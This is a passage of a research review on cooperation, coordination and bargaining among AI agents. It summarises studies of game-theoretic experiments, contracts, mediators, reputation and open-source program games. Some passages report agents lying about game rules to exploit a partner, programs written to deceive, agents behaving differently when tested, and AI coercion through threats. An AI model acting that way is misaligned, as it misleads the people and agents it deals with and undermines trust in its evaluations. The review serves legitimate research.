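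The best evidence of ability comes from a study by Chirra and colleagues, published on 30 November 2026. They gave each model two hours, without internet access, to write and revise a program that would play a game with independently written partners. The model could test its program only with copies of that program. In the kitchen where the reinforcement-learning agents dropped from 172 to 36, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with their own copies and 196 with programs from separate runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 198 and 191. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, and the pairing of these two models did best.

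Memory of the game probably doesn't explain this. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also did well in two kitchens the researchers had just designed. However, models trained on similar text may make similar assumptions about how a sensible partner would act, as people from the same culture often do.

Models can also learn a group's conventions by reading about them. In Hanabi, players give one another limited hints about cards that the holders cannot see, and the maximum score is 25. Fable's programs averaged 14.87 when paired with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. With a written description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

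Yet models can fail at much simpler games without this preparation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob can see the animal. Since they haven't agreed whether "on" means cat or dog, signalling to a stranger earns 0 on average if both meanings are equally likely. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points.

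Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each called its choice the natural one. When Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for both roles, pairs of programs by the same model averaged 9.75 points, but pairs by different models averaged −0.51. More reasoning helped some models far more than others. Between low and high reasoning effort, the rate at which Claude Opus 5 removed the wall rose from 0% to 74%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

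A short instruction to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game for the models that chose their moves directly. The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a convention. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 83 points to 50 because it took the safe option in every round.

The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their programs. The models needed this testing and revision to score consistently well with strangers, and weaker models did worse even with it. An agent that has to deal with a stranger immediately, with no chance to practice, may be in a situation closer to the one Hayler and colleagues studied.

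### Choosing to cooperate

Tests of disposition give less consistent results. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining units with a known probability. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units. If no one contributes, each keeps an expected 4 units at a 90% risk of catastrophe and 36 at a 10% risk. The group should therefore meet the target at the higher risk and contribute nothing at the lower one.

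In groups of identical models, four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone. The behaviour of such groups is closer to a habit of contributing a fair share than to a judgement about when cooperation is worthwhile, though they often look cooperative.

Cooperation was fragile in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, usually because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round and left the pool just short. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, so groups of Grok agents could make up for a Qwen agent's shortfall. Huynh and colleagues also cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, as an earlier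 warning because its societies of language-model agents overused a common resource.

Models from different developers can behave very differently in the same game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are not strictly comparable, because Opus played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. It is fairer to compare how each model responded to its partner's last move. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and about 1% after defection.

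Models that cooperate at similar rates for most of a game can also have different dispositions. In ten-round games with a known end, the main difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus appeared in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Opus still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Newer models also do not reliably behave like their predecessors. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Flash models.

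People usually cooperate less with strangers than with regular partners, but many models cooperate almost as much with both. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Among five models, the largest drop was from 93% to 88%, and one model cooperated in every round under both conditions. However, models do respond to information about a stranger. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation or played generously.

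### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two studies suggest that reasoning can make language models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game, in which members of a group of four decide whether to contribute to a benefit they all share, with 100 trials per condition. Cooperation dropped sharply when the model reasoned step by step before choosing, and it also fell when the model reconsidered its first answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models free-rode on others' contributions.

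Reasoning may help a model notice that free-riding pays in a single round, but this can't fully explain why models defect. Affonso found that who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models defected in one-round games whether or not they reasoned first.

### What the experimenter decides in advance

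Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is the right choice for that goal, so the result shows that models can follow the instruction and work out the game. It is weaker evidence of what they would do for a user who also cared about fairness or a good working relationship.

Huynh and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction by comparing a neutral description of their game with the same description plus a statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40 units.

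| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Adding one sentence nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini. Much of their apparent generosity may therefore have come from guessing what the experimenter wanted. Even with a clear goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high.

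The experimenter also decides what each outcome is worth. Outside a laboratory, an agent has to work out who gains, who loses and by how much, and stating the payoffs can change its choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) embeds games in realistic stories. When explicit payoffs were added to the stories, 14 models chose the option with the best total outcome less often, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Most models defected in prisoner's dilemmas presented without a story.

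Models may also recognise a textbook game and repeat the familiar answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that cooperated almost 100% of the time when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the payoffs had changed. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, their choices became erratic. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) proposes testing for this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer rewarded, then checking whether the model responds to the new payoffs or still gives that answer.

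### Training models to cooperate without being exploited

If a model's cooperation is partly a habit from its original training, further training might remove it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested this with several open models. Each model played against itself and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from its own reward. The moves in the prisoner's dilemma were labelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. In the repeated version, all the models at first did better than they would have under mutual defection, but they drifted towards mutual defection as training continued. They also became greedy in two games about dividing items.

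In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, and they exchange messages before proposing a split. If the player who values the coins more always takes all ten, each player averages about 50 points per round, since each has the better hand about half the time. If both always demand all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points. The models trained in the ordinary way told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins, forgoing the higher payoff.

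Piche and colleagues replaced this training with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for large models. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training reinforces each action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(now) + β × A₂(now) × (a discounted sum of the agent's own recent advantages),

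where A₂ is the co-player's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the co-player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. The result is something like tit-for-tat, without anyone having to define cooperation for each game.

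The table compares average points per round in Trust-and-Split for models that Piche and colleagues trained in three ways. The last column shows each model's score when paired with an agent that received ordinary training.

| Training | With its own copy | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 (greedy agent gets 50.6) |
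| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (greedy agent gets 30.0) |

Agents trained on the summed rewards cooperated best with each other but were the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. However, they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

A harder test is to train an agent to exploit a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort, the exploiter learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the exploiter found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, because that earned it more.

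This is good evidence that a language model can learn to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit, but the training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and the successful runs all used Qwen-2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. The high scores between cooperative agents came from pairing each agent with a copy of itself, so they do not show whether agents from separate runs would cooperate with each other.

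## Which rules make cooperation pay for self-interested AI agents?

Rules that change what agents gain by cooperating can make even selfish language models cooperate much of the time. In the main comparison so far, contracts with payments worked best, followed by mediators that act for the players, then repeated play, then reputation. None of these rules requires every developer to train a cooperative agent, but most need somebody to run and enforce them.

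### Four ways to change the game

Repeating a game gives each agent something to lose. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose each round has probability δ of being followed by another. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ),

and an agent that always defects expects

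3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 for steady cooperation and 3 − 2δ for the alternative, so cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.8, when a game lasts five rounds on average, cooperation earns 10 points and the alternative earns 7.

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can't retaliate themselves, but a public record lets strangers do it for them. If every later partner defects against an agent that has cheated, the calculation is the same as before, with δ now the chance of playing again with anyone. The difficulty is telling a cheat from an agent that punishes cheats. If A defects against B because B cheated someone, a partner who sees only A's defection may punish A for it. One solution is a norm called "standing", under which an agent loses good standing only by defecting against a partner in good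 standing. To apply this norm, an agent needs to know about its partner's past partners, and about their past partners as well.

A mediator is a third party that players may ask to move for them. It follows a plan that everyone has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Player A's payoffs are then as follows.

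| A's choice | B delegates | B defects | B cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperate without delegating** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the original game, A was tempted to defect and take 3 points from a cooperator. If B has delegated, A can no longer do this, because the mediator defects on B's behalf if A does not delegate. Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns more if B delegates.

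Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A lone defector gives 2 of its 3 points to the cooperator and keeps 1. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Unlike a fine, the payments don't reduce the total number of points. Both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect. This requirement matters because payments that players promise unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

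### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues proved that in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, a mediator or a contract lets the players get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Repeated play and reputation with full records also make this possible if the chance of another round is high enough.

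The proof uses a threat. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. The threat is credible because once the others return to that equilibrium, no player can do better by refusing to join them.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium. If B always defects, A gets 1 point whether or not it delegates, and a contract doesn't take effect if only A accepts it. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation under these rules, but not that they will reach it.

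### What language models did under each rule

The CoopEval benchmark, which Tewolde and colleagues published in April 2026, tested this with four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, three players each decided whether to contribute 1 point to a pool. The pool grew by half and was split equally, so a contributor got back only half a point from its own contribution. In a trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a business partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

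The last game, the traveller's dilemma, can be read as two sellers who each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets that price minus $2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, until both prices reach $2. Cooperation here means that both keep their price at $5, which their customers might consider collusion.

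Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For repeated play and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8 and agents could see the previous three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, voted for every proposal it approved of, and then played under the winner.

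The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what universal defection pays and 1 is what universal cooperation pays.

| Rule | All models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
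| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All the rules can support cooperation in theory, so the large differences come from how the models played. They probably arose because some rules left agents guessing more about each other. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is best whatever the co-player does, and delegating to a good mediator is never worse than defecting. Under repeated play, the best move depends on whether the co-player will reciprocate, which is harder to judge with more players. Repeated play achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public goods game, where players can't retaliate against a free-rider alone.

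The models were fairly good at writing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. Much of the gap between mediators and contracts came from GPT-4o and the Qwen model, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator even when it was good.

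Contracts can produce a high average but an uneven split, because payments can give one player more than it would get under full cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale above, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, averaged 0.56. So even when a contract prevents cheating, the players may still have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

The selection column comes from a simulation of what might happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned them the most. The six models began with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps, those with above-average payoffs gained share while the others lost it. Without any added rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated. With repeated play, a mediator or a contract, it drove out the models that cooperated badly. Competition between models may therefore help or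 harm cooperation, depending on the rules they play under.

This is encouraging evidence, but the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models. It included no agent trained or built to find loopholes in a contract or win votes for a biased mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

### Why reputation did badly, and whether agents can learn it

The models didn't reward good reputations, so they gave each other no reason to earn one by cooperating. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. They cooperated even less when given the extended records that the "standing" norm requires. In the prisoner's dilemma with reputations, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, which is the reverse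 of what the calculation above predicts.

Agents might do better if they learned a reputation system from experience. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten small agents that each kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. At each step, an agent combined its own scores with those of its neighbours in a network, which works like gossip. It then played a game with a random partner and updated that partner's score based on their last two meetings. Nobody told the agents which behaviour deserved a high score, or how to treat a partner who had one.

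The main test was a donation game, in which an agent could give up 0.3 of its own reward to give another agent 0.5. Agents trained with this method learned to cooperate in all three types of network that the researchers tried. Agents that used a standard algorithm without reputations ended up defecting even in an easier version, where helping took only 0.1. Cooperation dropped when the researchers removed gossip and never emerged when they removed direct experience. In the Coin Game described earlier, the improvement was only moderate.

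Song and colleagues describe the learning as driven entirely by rewards from the game, but training also pushed each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores, so the designers did encourage a shared standard. When all the agents were connected to one another, they developed a strange standard, tending to defect against partners with whom they had just cooperated and to cooperate with those against whom they had defected. An outsider would struggle to join such a group without first learning its customs. A learning agent in a mixed population also cooperated slightly less with partners who cooperated unconditionally, because it could exploit them with little harm to its reputation.

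### Commitment through readable code

Software agents, unlike people, can let others read the program that will make their decisions. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses a move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 points, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. The arrangement is fragile, since a single extra space in one of the programs would make both defect.

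Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a more flexible program that they call "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program, because a valid proof guarantees that the other program will cooperate.

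It is less obvious what happens when the program meets its own copy. Each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for the same proof. Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the copies would defect. In fact they cooperate, if the length limit is high enough:

1. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a proof within the limit, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
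2. This follows from the code alone, so the copies' proof system can establish that P is true if P has a short proof.
3. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that a system which can prove this kind of self-fulfilling statement can also prove P itself. Critch had earlier extended the theorem to proofs of limited length.
4. Both copies therefore find a proof of P, and they cooperate.

The same logic can also prevent cooperation, even between programs that seem friendlier. If a program cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect, two copies of it will both defect, because the self-fulfilling statement is now that both will defect.

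Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what would happen between the suspicious program and the trusting one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of the outcome for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit the suspicious program, so it must defect while the trusting one cooperates.

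To use this in practice, agents would need to find proofs quickly. Searching blindly takes exponentially longer as the proofs get longer, though Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try a known proof first. The code must also be simple enough to prove things about, which a neural network with billions of parameters is not. Most importantly, the code each agent shows the other must be the code that makes its decision. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can secretly swap in a program that looks the same to the other but behaves differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing the other agent doesn't solve this if the agent can tell a test from the real interaction.

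But partial knowledge can be enough. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs, varying their transparency to one another from 0 (no information) to 1 (the exact program). When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident about their opponent, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but high transparency also allowed full cooperation under the opposite assumption.

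Language models could read code instead of proving things about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Today's models would probably do better, but their predictions would still lack the guarantee that makes the proof-based program safe. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs to play against each other. When told to deceive where it helped, the model wrote programs that feinted and tried to exploit their opponents, but they did not earn substantially more than those opponents.

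### Who would run the rules?

In the CoopEval experiments, the researchers' software kept the records, carried out the mediator's plan and collected every payment, all without errors or fees, but outside a laboratory somebody has to do this work.

| Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Repeated play | Lasting identities and a good chance of meeting again |
| Reputation | Accurate records, and no easy way to return under a new name |
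| Mediator | A third party that can act for the agents and will follow its published plan |
| Contract | Someone to check what each agent did and to enforce payment |
| Readable code | Assurance that the displayed program is the one running |

Repeated play needs the least help. Mediators and contracts need much more, but they worked better. Contracts are especially demanding when the parties can't easily observe cooperation. For example, if a contract pays a seller's agent for describing a used car honestly, someone has to check whether the description was honest. A mediator could be biased, because a company that runs one for its own agents and its rivals' would have an obvious reason to favour its own.

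Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could sometimes cooperate without an enforcer. Two organisations would inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each already has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling, much as it is for the two programs. The statement adds no penalties, so cooperation depends on thorough inspections and on neither side changing its policy afterwards.

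*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers these problems on the scale of a whole market. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with one another, often too fast for humans to oversee individual deals. In one of their examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. The researchers also discuss auctions for allocating resources, and digital credentials that would help agents decide which others to trust.

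Tomašev and colleagues call such a market a "sandbox economy" and ask how far trouble inside it could spread to the human economy. A separate currency, with oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, might keep something like the 2010 flash crash from spreading. Complete isolation would make the market useless, since agents need it to book real hotels and buy real goods. Fair rules would not make outcomes equal either. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and the gap could widen as agents negotiate more often.

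They expect a loosely bounded market to arise by default, because no single company or government controls how separate the market is from the rest of the economy. Setting up good rules is therefore a social dilemma. Everyone might benefit from a trustworthy mediator or a shared system of records, but each company would prefer that others pay for it, and a company whose agents already get the best deals may want neither.

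## How do AI agents bargain, and why does bargaining break down?

AI agents usually reach a deal when they only have to settle a price, and the agent with the stronger underlying model tends to get better terms. Harder negotiations can fail even when both sides would prefer any available deal to none. They can fail because the agents follow different standards of fairness, hide information, doubt each other's promises or commit to incompatible demands.

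### Choosing between reasonable deals

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, many disputes have several, and each side prefers a different one. Suppose agents A and B can choose from three deals, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. The payoffs without a deal, here (0, 0), are called the disagreement point.

| | A gets | B gets | Total | Product | Worse-off side gets |
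|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal 1** | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1,600 | 20 |
| **Deal 2** | 50 | 40 | 90 | 2,000 | 40 |
| **Deal 3** | 43 | 43 | 86 | 1,849 | 43 |

Switching from any of these deals to another makes somebody worse off, so the Pareto test can't decide between them. Three well-known rules can, but they give three different answers:

- The utilitarian rule selects the largest total, which is Deal 1.
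- The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the two sides' gains over the disagreement point and selects the largest product, which is Deal 2.
- The egalitarian rule selects the deal with the largest gain for whichever side gains less, which is Deal 3.

The scale of an AI agent's reward is usually arbitrary, yet it can change which deal two of the rules select. If B's developer doubled all of B's rewards, B's preferences would stay the same, but the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would both switch to Deal 2. The Nash rule would still select Deal 2, because doubling B's rewards doubles every product.

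The Nash rule depends on what each side would get without a deal. If A had another offer worth 30, its gains from the three deals would be 50, 20 and 13. The products would then be 1,000, 800 and 559, so the rule would choose Deal 1 instead, giving A 30 more points even though A never took the other offer.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

Two companies might train negotiating agents separately, each with a reasonable standard of fairness, and then find that the agents can't agree. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, 2021).

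Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the larger total payoff, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. The Nash rule favours choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Neither player can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to cheat, and any failure comes from disagreement about where to go.

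Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, and others with a kind of tit-for-tat that learns to maximise a chosen measure of welfare and punishes a co-player that deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the concert game and a lopsided version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents did somewhat worse when they had the same welfare measure and much worse when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no explicit welfare measure, but separate runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, so these agents also failed with partners from other runs.

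In the lopsided Coin Game, two players can take a coin together, which benefits one of them more, or a player can take a coin of its own colour alone. Taking every shared coin gives the largest total payoff, but an agent that cares about equality accepts that the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a coin alone. The table shows scores for pairs of tit-for-tat agents, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible result under one of the two standards, total payoff or equality.

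| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The clash of standards was disastrous (0.12) when the disadvantaged player cared about equality and its partner wanted the largest total, but nearly harmless (0.92) when the standards were swapped. This is probably because a disadvantaged player that cares about equality sometimes takes a coin alone, which its partner mistakes for cheating and punishes. A disadvantaged player that wants the largest total never takes a coin alone, so its partner has nothing to punish.

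Stastny and colleagues call the "either" agents norm-adaptive. Such an agent first checks whether its co-player is following another standard on its list. If so, it picks again at random from the list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. Making one agent norm-adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

However, when a flexible agent meets an agent with a single fixed standard, it ends up following that standard, so each developer has a reason to make its own agent inflexible. If both developers do this, their agents clash again. Stastny and colleagues proved that a version of this trade-off remains even when the agents can communicate. Beyond a certain point, making a policy work better with agents that follow other standards also makes it exploitable.

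### Why deals fail even when both sides agree on what is fair

The agents in those experiments knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely do. Suppose a seller has an item that is worthless to it. The buyer values the item at either 100 or 40, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. At a price of 40, the item always sells and the seller earns 40. At a price of 100, it sells half the time and the seller earns 50 on average. So the seller does best by asking for 100, and half the time it loses a sale that would have helped both sides. A buyer who values the item at 40 can't solve this by saying so, because a buyer who values it at 100 would say the same.

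Changing the rules of the negotiation can't always fix this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an impossibility result that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. If the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless somebody subsidises the trades or forces people to take part.

Bargaining sometimes breaks down because one side can't make a believable promise. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute 100 units of resources. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything but would lose 10 units in the fight, so each would expect 40. An even split would give each 50. But if A will be strong enough to win 90% of fights next year, B would then expect 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting, and A could demand almost everything. A can promise not to do this, but B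 has good reason to doubt the promise and may prefer to fight now. An enforceable contract would solve the problem, but there may be nobody who can enforce one on the most powerful parties.

The ability to commit firmly also creates risks. Suppose A commits to accepting only Deal 1, and B commits to accepting only Deal 3. Each commitment would have worked if the other side had stayed flexible, but together they leave both sides with 0. Software may be able to bind itself more firmly than people can, for example by showing its code. Firmer commitments help if one side commits and the other sees it in time, but they make things worse if both commit at once.

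Threats work by making the disagreement point worse for the other side. If A can credibly threaten to make B lose 40 points if there is no deal, B's gains over having no deal rise to 60, 80 and 83 for the three deals. The Nash products are now 4,800, 4,000 and 3,569, so the rule selects Deal 1 instead of Deal 2. A gets 30 points more than under Deal 2 and B gets 20 fewer, although A never has to carry out the threat. But carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it too, so B may not believe A unless A has committed itself to carrying it out. If B has also committed itself to ignoring threats, A will carry out the threat and both will lose.

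The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding a project by Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' ability to coerce others. This is difficult partly because some of the abilities that enable coercion, such as making credible commitments, are also essential for cooperation.

Jesse Clifton argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that bargaining failures between very powerful AI systems could be catastrophic. Even rational agents can have secrets or be unable to make believable promises, so intelligence alone doesn't remove the causes of these failures. The damage from a war or a carried-out threat would grow with the power of the systems involved, and could happen even if each system faithfully served its owner.

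The main uncertainty is whether advanced systems would be much better than people at avoiding such outcomes. They might be able to verify each other's intentions, share private information selectively or agree on a trusted mediator. But they might also make faster and firmer threats. Clifton's argument gives a reason to study the problem early, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Making a failed bargain less harmful

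Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) proposed a way to limit the damage when bargaining breaks down. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game, or to the agents' instructions, that guarantees every party an outcome at least as good as it would have got without the change, and nobody has to predict what that original outcome would have been.

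For example, suppose two owners send AI agents to settle a dispute, and each agent can insist or yield. If both insist, they fight.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Replacing the dispute with a payment of 2 to each owner wouldn't be safe, because an owner whose agent would have won 4 would be worse off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes the same point about replacing a game of chicken with a fixed $5 for each player. Whether the players benefit depends on how they would have played.

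The owners could instead arrange that when both agents insist, nobody fights and each side gets 0. They would also instruct the agents to choose as if that outcome still gave each side −10. The other three outcomes would stay the same, and this one would improve from −10 to 0 for both owners. Neither owner could end up worse off, and they wouldn't have to agree on which agent should yield.

The instruction is essential. Suppose both agents choose at random, in the proportions that form a Nash equilibrium.

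| | How often each agent insists | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
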